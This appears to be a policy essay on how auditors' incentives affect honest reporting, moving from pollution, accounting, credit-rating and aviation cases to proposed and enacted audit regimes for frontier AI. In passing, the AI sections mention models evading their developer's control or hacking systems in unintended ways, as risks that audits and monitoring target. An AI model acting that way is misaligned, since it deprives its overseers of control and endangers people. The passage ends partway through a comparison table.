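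If an audit firm would lose its licence for a dishonest audit, it will be honest when the chance of being caught is greater than the share of its profits that comes from the client. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the firm's business.

| Client's share of profits | Value of keeping the client | 5% chance of being caught (expected penalty $0.5 million) | 20% chance of being caught (expected penalty $2 million) |
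|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.2 million | Honest | Honest |
| 10% | $1 million | False | Honest |
| 40% | $4 million | False | False |

Auditors with few possible clients, such as those who evaluate frontier AI models, are likely to be near the bottom of this table.

If re-checks cover 20% of reports but expose only half of the false reports they cover, a false report has a 10% chance of being caught. If an honest report has only a one in four chance of losing the client, the value at stake falls to a quarter. But if two other clients of the same size would also leave for a more lenient auditor, the value at stake triples.

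If a regulator assigns the auditor, the company cannot dismiss the auditor, and *V* falls to about zero. Even a small chance of being caught should then be enough to keep the auditor honest. The company could still offer a bribe, but it would have to exceed the auditor's expected penalty, so a higher chance of being caught also makes bribery more expensive.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a regulator changes these incentives. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons. The firm measures pollution in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution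 regulator.

The system already had safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports. One plant made up only about 7% of a fully booked team's work, so even a modest chance of losing the certificate should have kept the team honest. But the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it hardly reviewed them. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

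The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
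- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, whose auditors had not been expecting it. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges found:

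| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings, and the new rules cut that by about 80%. The readings for soot and dust from boilers show how the auditors did it. Under the old rules, they reported 73% of these readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. The re-checks put only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. The practice continued under the new rules, when auditors put 39% of these readings in that range and the re-checks put 14% there.

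Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules. So the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of this difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The overall difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues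 capped the most extreme readings, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator enforced it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Only the dirtiest plants had much to fear from an accurate report, and they were the ones that cleaned up. If the regulator had never punished anyone, the reports would presumably still have improved, but pollution would not have fallen.

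The researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions, including one about how much harm the pollution does.

### Which change made the difference?

The Gujarat experiment cannot show which change made auditors more honest, because every plant under the new rules got the assigned auditor, the central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks together. The sample was too small to test each change separately. The experiment does not prove that clients should not pay their auditors, since auditors still paid by the plants might have done just as well under the same re-checks.

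Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, re-checks and the higher fee depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If audits were re-checked but auditors were not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the sampling would have to skip some of it. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

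Evidence on the individual parts of the new rules is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under these rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. The researchers had not randomised this change, and it coincided with a new allocation of auditors, so the bonus may not explain the whole increase. Reports had also been less favourable to plants from the beginning, when nobody had announced any penalty for a bad re-check. Under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after a re-check at one of their plants, which suggests that re-checks have some effect of their own. The extra income probably did little by itself, since audit firms working under both sets of rules had that money whichever plant they were auditing.

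In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors and bar them from auditing a business in which they have a financial interest. But the rules leave the audit fee and how auditors are paid to later guidelines. They also still mention audits that the company itself assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises gaps in how the rules allocate authority and provide for transparency. If companies choose and pay some of these auditors, those auditors will have much the same incentives as auditors in Gujarat had under the old rules.

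### Inspecting the accountants

In the United States, listed companies still hire and pay their auditors, but a separate board now inspects the auditors' work. Congress created this body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. The board can fine audit firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

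Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, tested the effect of these inspections in a 2016 study. Many foreign companies with shares listed in the United States use auditors from their own countries, and some governments refused to let the Board inspect those auditors. Lamoreaux found that auditors whom the Board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that admitted the inspectors may have had stricter auditors anyway, but the result suggests that inspection helps even when the client pays the auditor.

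A large accounting firm fits the condition for honest reporting because it has hundreds of clients and few of them matter much to its total profit. But the partner in charge of one big client may depend on it far more than the firm does. If she makes the judgement, the condition applies to the client's share of her income rather than the firm's.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but the large ones now charge the borrower. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for four years the two rated the same bonds while only Moody's charged the borrower.

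*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that while only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, which the researchers used as measures of a greater conflict of interest.

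Higher ratings aren't necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reinterprets the same change as an improvement. A borrower that has a contract with an agency may give it non-public information. The study found that the more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits, and that agencies charging issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies charging investors.

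Payment by issuers probably inflated some ratings, but investors may have been better informed overall. Better information could explain why the ratings rose and also became more accurate. It less naturally explains why they rose where fees were high, although large borrowers may have had more information to share. Another study, which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared an agency that charges issuers with one that charges investors. The gap between their ratings of the same company was wider when the agency paid by issuers had more business at stake.

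Charging investors also creates a conflict, because an investor who already owns a bond wants it rated highly. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which the client's position biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating.

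### Unconscious bias and the limits of disclosure

The condition for honest reporting assumes that auditors know when they are lying. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. In one of their experiments, participants received the same information about a company for sale, but some acted as the buyer's auditor and others as the seller's. The seller's auditors thought the company was worth more, even when the researchers paid them for accurate private estimates.

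If the bias is unconscious, the threat of a penalty may not remove it, because auditors will not think the threat applies to them. The Gujarat evidence doesn't settle this, because although the same firms changed their reports when their incentives changed, a firm that invents a reading knows it is doing so. An auditor who has to judge whether a control system is "adequate" can much more easily be biased without realising it.

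A common remedy is to make auditors disclose their conflicts so that readers can allow for them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in an experiment published in 2005. Participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins they had seen only briefly. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely gave them a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. When the second group had to disclose how they were paid, they exaggerated even more. Participants trusted them less, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were worse than without the disclosure.

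The advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or they may have expected the guessers to discount their figures. The guessers could not tell how large a correction to make. Readers can tell from a disclosed conflict of interest which way a report may lean, but rarely how far. The experiment involved strangers and small sums, and professionals with reputations to protect might react differently, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

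### The Energy Department's advisers

The US Energy Department's loan office, which had backed Solyndra, is a useful test because one party chose some of its advisers and another paid them. In December 2024, the department's inspector general warned in a memo, *Interim Findings* (Donaldson, 2024), that the office was not properly managing its contractors' conflicts of interest.

The contractors fell into two groups. The office paid more than 300 contract staff from its own budget to help process applications. The second group, made up of engineers, lawyers and market analysts, vetted individual projects as third-party advisers. In its reply to the memo, the office said that it selected these advisers from standing lists and that the applicants paid them, which it called standard practice in project finance.

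The applicants did not choose their own reviewers, but Donaldson worried that the reviewers might also be working for applicants. The office kept no record that would show this. When her staff examined 18 projects, the office could name the applicant's engineering advisers for only three.

The full audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Loan Programs Office's Management of Contractor Conflicts of Interest* (2025), found several overlaps that the Loan Programs Office had not known about. One contractor was working for an applicant while also working for the office on other projects. One of the two companies behind the office's main contractor was managing an applicant's project, so its staff could have ended up reviewing their own company's work. Officials said that few firms had the necessary experience, which makes such overlaps hard to avoid.

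Although the applicant doesn't choose the adviser here, the adviser can still have a conflict of interest. Suppose it earns 20% of its profits from the loan office and 80% from energy companies like the applicant. A harsh report may please the office but put off the companies that provide most of the adviser's profits.

The loan office also relied on contractors to disclose their own conflicts. It repeatedly said it had handed over every disclosure, but a quick search of emails turned up 13 more. Only one of those from the main contractor had reached the official who was supposed to evaluate them. The auditors also reviewed 25 waivers that let firms work despite a conflict. In 22 cases, the office had accepted the firm's word that it was following a plan to contain the conflict, without reading the plan. The inspector general had found in 2012 that the office had no system for tracking law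 firms' waivers, and the office said it had set one up. But during the new audit, staff still had to piece the records together from emails and shared folders.

The office said in its defence that the investigators had gone through 112 files without finding an actual conflict. Donaldson answered that nobody could find conflicts without the information needed to identify them, which seems right. The office also pointed out that it had lost less than 3% of the nearly $35 billion it had lent over 15 years. This is some evidence that its advisers were doing a decent job, although newer loans have had less time to fail. Donaldson wanted the office to hold back the $22 billion in loans and guarantees it planned to complete before the change of president in January 2025, which was a drastic remedy for conflicts she had not shown to exist. In August 2025, under the new administration, the office's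 management accepted both of the full audit's recommendations, including a central system for tracking who works for whom.

The office also argued in its reply that these advisers put no federal money at risk because applicants paid them. The fees did not come from federal money, but if a biased report leads to a bad loan, taxpayers bear the loss, which can be hundreds of times larger than the fee.

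### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

In US aviation certification, the client does more than pay, because its own employees do part of the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows Boeing employees to check designs and approve many of them on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays these employees and, while it was developing the 737 MAX, also selected them.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after new flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees with delegated powers who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that some employees with these powers knew about safety concerns and did not pass them on to the FAA.

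An employee who approves her employer's work for the FAA gets all her income from the company she is checking. If an honest objection were certain to make her lose her job, she would have no financial reason to object, however likely a false approval was to be caught. The real risk is lower. If it is 10%, and being caught would end her career, the chance of being caught has to be above 10% to give her a financial reason to object. But the FAA delegates this work partly because it has too few engineers to do it all, so it may struggle to check even one approval in ten.

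This conflict of interest alone does not explain the crashes. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. This was fraud by the proposer, and it could have misled independent reviewers too. Flying had also become much safer over decades of delegation.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individuals Boeing selects and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. Boeing still pays them. Under the four tests of independence, the law changes who appoints the reviewers and limits who can punish them, which may matter more than who pays them.

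### The case for letting the client pay

The best defence of having the client pay starts with expertise. An auditor that has worked with a company for years knows where to look, while a new one has to spend time and money learning the business. Duflo and colleagues accept that in complex fields such as accounting, a regulator might do better to assign auditors for longer than a year. A company can also hire an auditor as soon as it needs one, while a public agency may have to wait for a budget. And it seems fair that a business that creates a risk, rather than taxpayers, should pay for checking it.

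Defenders also argue that auditors protect their reputations. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, holds that the ratings market produces accurate ratings even though issuers pay, and asks whether the model has lessons for other fields, such as certifying the safety of new products. Even in Gujarat, there was some evidence that audit firms known for accuracy could charge more.

Reputation works best when the people who rely on a report can later see whether it was right. Investors notice when a highly rated bond defaults. People who live downstream from a textile factory cannot measure the chemicals in the water, and if the regulator doesn't either, a careless auditor keeps its good reputation. Safety certification falls between these two cases, because a dangerous product may work perfectly for years before anyone finds out that it is dangerous.

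A company can pay for its audit, which is faster and saves taxpayers money, without choosing the auditor. Gujarat could charge every plant 45,000 rupees, put the money into a pool and assign the auditors itself. The researchers raised the money for their pool, so the experiment did not test whether plants would accept such a charge. The Energy Department's loan office already separates paying from choosing in a similar way.

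A better argument for letting the company choose is that it often knows which auditors understand its process. A regulator could address this by assigning auditors from a list of specialists for several years at a time. But if only two or three firms have the skills, each will expect to work for the same company again, perhaps under a private contract. Random assignment then removes much less of the conflict of interest than it did among the dozens of audit firms in Gujarat, and the regulator has to rely more on re-checks.

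## Who writes the rules for audits of frontier AI

Assigning auditors at random and re-checking their findings can make them report honestly on whether a company meets a standard. These measures don't help if the company wrote a weak standard for itself, and frontier AI developers largely write their own standards. By late 2026, two American states had passed laws on AI audits, the EU had rules on outside evaluation, and six companies had signed a White House accord. Most of these rules concern the assessor and leave the developer to set its own policy.

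### A limit the company can move

A developer's safety framework sets both how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. For example, an AI company might promise not to release a model without extra safeguards if the model succeeds in more than half of 20 simulated cyberattacks. The company would then have chosen the threshold, the attacks and what counts as success.

A model that would succeed 60% of the time in the long run is over this limit, but if each attack is an independent trial, it has about a 24% chance of succeeding in ten or fewer of the 20 and passing by luck. If the company runs the test three times and counts only the lowest score, the chance of passing rises to about 57%. An auditor who checks the company against its framework will not object to this unless the framework specifies how many runs count. The company writes that framework itself, whereas the loan officers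 who retyped an application until it passed had to get around a rule someone else had written.

A company can also change the limit itself. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one overtake it. But how much risk the public should bear for that reason is a policy question, and Anthropic decided it while being one of the competitors. An auditor who compared Anthropic's conduct with its policy in January and again in March would have applied two different standards.

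OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, and Critical is the highest. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, and two days later began giving selected customers access. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

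To its credit, OpenAI publicly gave its own model the worse grade, which did the launch some harm. A company that only wanted a convenient answer could have kept calling the evidence unclear. However, OpenAI also decided which safeguards a Critical model needed and whether it had them, and no outside assessor had the power to refuse approval.

Developers have some claim to write the first draft of the rules, since they know their models best and a limit fixed in law might be out of date within a year. Publishing the rules also lets critics compare them with the company's conduct, and critics noticed when Anthropic changed its pledge.

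### Committees inside the company

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company employees, advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Under the 2025 framework, the company's leadership could accept or reject the group's advice, and the board could reverse the leadership's decision.

OpenAI made a stronger commitment when it restructured in October 2025. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, the board's Safety and Security Committee may halt a release even if the model is within the framework's limits. Unlike an auditor who checks compliance, the committee can therefore object that the limits are too loose.

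Under Anthropic's policy before the February rewrite, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on safeguards. They shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust had no formal veto over a release, but it can choose a majority of the board, so its objections would probably have some influence.

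Directors are harder to punish than staff, but they may see only what the staff show them. The risk committees that the Dodd-Frank Act required American banks to set up had the same weakness. A committee's veto is more effective if its members can question the people who ran the tests directly, rather than through the managers who want the launch.

### California credentials the auditors

California has passed two laws on AI auditors, and neither requires developers to be audited. The first, SB 813, originally went much further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version in which the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and developers would have been immune from civil lawsuits over harm caused by certified models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes another version, which offered a presumption that the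 developer had taken reasonable care. The injured person could try to rebut it.

Legislators removed both rewards, either of which would have created strong demand for audits and equally strong demand for lenient ones. If a certificate could defeat a $1 billion lawsuit, a developer would pay a lot for one and avoid any certifier known for refusing them.

They also removed a proposed state commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems. The commission was probably the greater loss, because it could have set policy for the developers. A California Assembly analysis of one draft describes audits against an "advanced safety standard" and audits of compliance with state law.

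The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary credential for AI auditors. California's Government Operations Agency will designate some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must show their expertise and propose the tests and methods they would use. The company they assess must not control them. It may pay them market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and these must take into account conflicts of interest and false statements in audit reports.

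The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards. These groups must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will influence the standards but not have sole control of them.

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to one of these standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat it as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning is unclear. This gives companies a modest reason to hire an auditor and some reason to prefer a lenient one, but a judge can still ask how good the audit was.

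Each IVO has to report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, and on changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. The law does not require it to report what it found at any company, so legislators will be able to judge whether an IVO appears sound and independent, but not whether it ever fails a company.

BSA, which represents software companies, opposed the bill as premature and argued that it did too little to ensure that IVOs were competent. The objection about competence has some merit, even if BSA's members might prefer no audits at all. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. A credential can show that an auditor follows the accepted method, but some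 risks don't have an accepted method yet.

### The auditor's own ties

California's second law, AB 1405, covers more auditors than the IVO credential. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 without registering with the state. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An outside team that only measures how well a model can hack would probably not be covered.

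An earlier California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks. An auditor checking whether a developer complies with its framework would test the company against limits it chose itself.

AB 1405 is most useful on conflicts of interest. It bars auditors from taking a job if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although a reasonable fee alone doesn't count. Auditors also may not review their own work, so a consulting firm that designed a developer's system for detecting dangerous requests cannot later audit that system.

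An audit firm may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. For example, an engineer who ran a developer's cyber tests until March could not audit those tests that September, but a former salesperson could join the team.

Legislators weakened the rule on auditors who go to work for developers. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply soon afterwards. AI companies can pay far more than most audit firms, so the hope of a job may influence auditors more than the fee, which goes to their employer.

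Licensed accountants can satisfy these independence rules by following their own profession's standards instead. This avoids duplication and involves the state accountancy board, which has experience policing auditors because it investigates complaints about licensed accountants. But the board's expertise is in financial controls, and an accountant who meets the profession's independence standards may not know how to test an AI model.

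The auditor gives its report to the developer, but the law doesn't require the developer to show it to anyone else. The report must describe the audit's results and limits, including any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the Attorney General. Auditors may not stop their employees from reporting misconduct to the authorities.

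Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026, and nine days later ordered the agency to carry them out faster. The criteria for IVOs are now due by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028. The registry should open in 2027, although Mondaq's account gives both May and December as the opening month. The order also called for recommendations on stronger rules by November 2026.

### Illinois requires an audit

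Illinois has gone further on compulsion. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and that it requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. No other state had done this. (Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.)

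The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties.

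Legislators decided which harms matter by defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon or evading its developer's control.

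The developer still decides how likely such a disaster must be before it has to act. Suppose it estimates that releasing a model would add a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 50 people. The law sets no limit on that probability, so a company whose framework tolerates 1 in 500 and one whose framework tolerates 1 in 100,000 could both pass the audit, although the first accepts 200 times as much risk. The first company could even loosen its limit, provided that it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

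The audit can still catch a company that promised tests and skipped them, or gave its safety staff no real authority, since the auditor must assess internal controls in detail. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. Developers would therefore find it harder to make impressive promises and quietly ignore them, though they might respond by promising less.

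The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The Illinois text does not explicitly bar auditors from reviewing their own work or assigning recent employees of the developer to the audit, though it requires "generally accepted auditing standards" and disclosure of conflicts of interest in the report.

Few companies are large enough for the audit duty to apply. If a specialist auditor had four of them as clients, each bringing in equal revenue, honesty would make financial sense only if the chance of being caught in a false report exceeded 25%, even if being caught meant losing the whole business. The Illinois text doesn't provide for re-checks like those in Gujarat, so the risk of being caught would have to come from a whistleblower, a later incident or a sceptical state official.

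Illinois gives auditors fairly generous access. They get all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. These restrictions are a reasonable precaution against theft, but they make it harder for auditors to check a complicated claim or defend a finding later.

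Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Investors, rivals and journalists can then look for the auditor's criticisms. The developer initially decides what to redact, but the law allows redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and the developer must describe and justify each one as far as those reasons permit.

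Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the civil penalty at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company that must have an audit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a bad report will probably matter more than the fine.

### Europe keeps a power of its own

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Developers must meet these duties whether or not they sign the code. Signatories that develop the most capable models write their own frameworks, including the criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, and give them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

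The developer also promises that qualified independent outsiders will evaluate each model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's conditions. The developer can also do without them if it searched early and could not appoint anyone suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. This second exception is hard to avoid while there are so few evaluators, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered too little time or access.

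The developer chooses these evaluators, but any reports they produce go to the AI Office with the developer's own report on the model, so a regulator sees them even if they are not published.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can evaluate a model itself if the company's documents don't show whether the company complies, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

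This is the strongest outside check among these regimes, because the developer neither picks the assessor nor controls the result. But the Commission doesn't have to approve a model before release, so a dangerous model could be in use for some time before an evaluation is finished. The check will also have little effect if the Commission rarely uses it or cannot hire people who understand the models.

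The Commission may both assess an AI model and decide what to do about it, whereas the EU separates these two jobs in food safety. A separate panel of scientists can warn the Commission about a model, but the warning is advisory. If the Commission wanted to attract AI investment, or to look tough on American companies, its evaluators might feel pressure to reach conclusions that suited it. Appointing independent experts and publishing their conclusions would reduce that danger.

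### The White House Accord

The US government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls and audits, under which each company will:

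- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, covering areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to ensure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work
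- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but National Law Review explains that it creates no legal duty, carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It also sets no auditor qualifications, independence test or audit methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

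Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls and give that firm a narrow scope. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but the example is sound. AB 1405 would stop a developer from hiring such a firm for a covered audit, but not from narrowing the audit's scope.

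A more basic weakness of the wording is that the outside assessor has to find out whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intended. A filter designed to stop 60% of requests for help with a chemical weapon is operating as intended if it stops 60%. The assessor could report this accurately without asking whether letting through the other 40% is acceptable. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company choose between different kinds of work. One company might have an outsider attack its safeguards for a month, while another might have an accountant check that staff had filled in the right forms.

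The promise about the board is valuable because it lets outside assessors bypass managers who want a launch. At banks too, a risk officer's direct line to the board seemed to matter more than whether a committee existed. But the accord does not specify what the directors must do about a serious finding, or whether a launch must wait until they have done it.

The accord's signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord's light approach with Trump's June order, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Government examiners would not depend on the developer for their fees, but the developer can decline the examination.

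### Standards from the people who do the testing

Evaluators have begun to write professional standards, which could fill some of these gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models, has proposed AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, its access and what it discloses about the work. These conditions are close to the four tests of independence used earlier for a space agency's engineer. A common minimum also helps evaluators bargain. If a developer offers three days with a model and demands the right to block the report, one evaluator might accept for fear of losing the work to another, but several that had adopted the same standard could all refuse.

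AEF-1 covers the conditions of an evaluation, not how safe a model has to be. An evaluator could meet it fully and still have only the developer's own limit to compare the results with.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, while at the higher levels they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. The levels measure confidence in the findings, not safety, so a high-level audit could still find that a company is reckless.

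Suppose a developer claims that it tested its new model for cyber capabilities and found it below the limit. At the first level, AAL-1, an auditor might repeat the tests on a model the company supplied and accept its word that customers would get the same one. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read internal test records, interview staff and examine how managers decided to release the model. At AAL-4, the auditor should be able to rule out any deception large enough to matter, such as a hidden second set of test results.

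Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so nobody can offer an audit that would catch a determined fraud like the one that may have misled Solyndra's lenders. If a developer advertises an "independent audit" without giving the level, the public cannot tell which kind it was.

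They would also give auditors a larger role than the American laws do. Auditors would choose their own measures as well as apply outside standards. They would also consider the theft of models and social harms such as addiction to AI, neither of which the White House Accord mentions. A finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, for example because the developer had changed the model. By contrast, an annual audit in Illinois could be months out of date when a new model appears.

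To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, including the one that California's legislators dropped. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A new body would inspect the auditors, much as the American accounting board does, and the government would have final approval of its standards, which would give someone other than the developers real influence over policy.

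Several of the people who wrote these proposals work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if governments adopted the proposals. That is a reason for a government to check the standards before requiring them, but a weak reason to let developers write them instead, since developers have more at stake.

Accountants and insurers are already selling standards. Desai describes a joint product from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI insurance company, that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Business customers may find this useful, but a standard for office agents need not cover whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon.

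### Five regimes compared

The table sets out who fills the main roles under each arrangement. "Developer" in the last column includes its board.

| Regime | Sets the standard | Picks the auditor or evaluator | Pays | Receives the report | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | Developer | Developer | Developer, if anyone | Developer | Developer |
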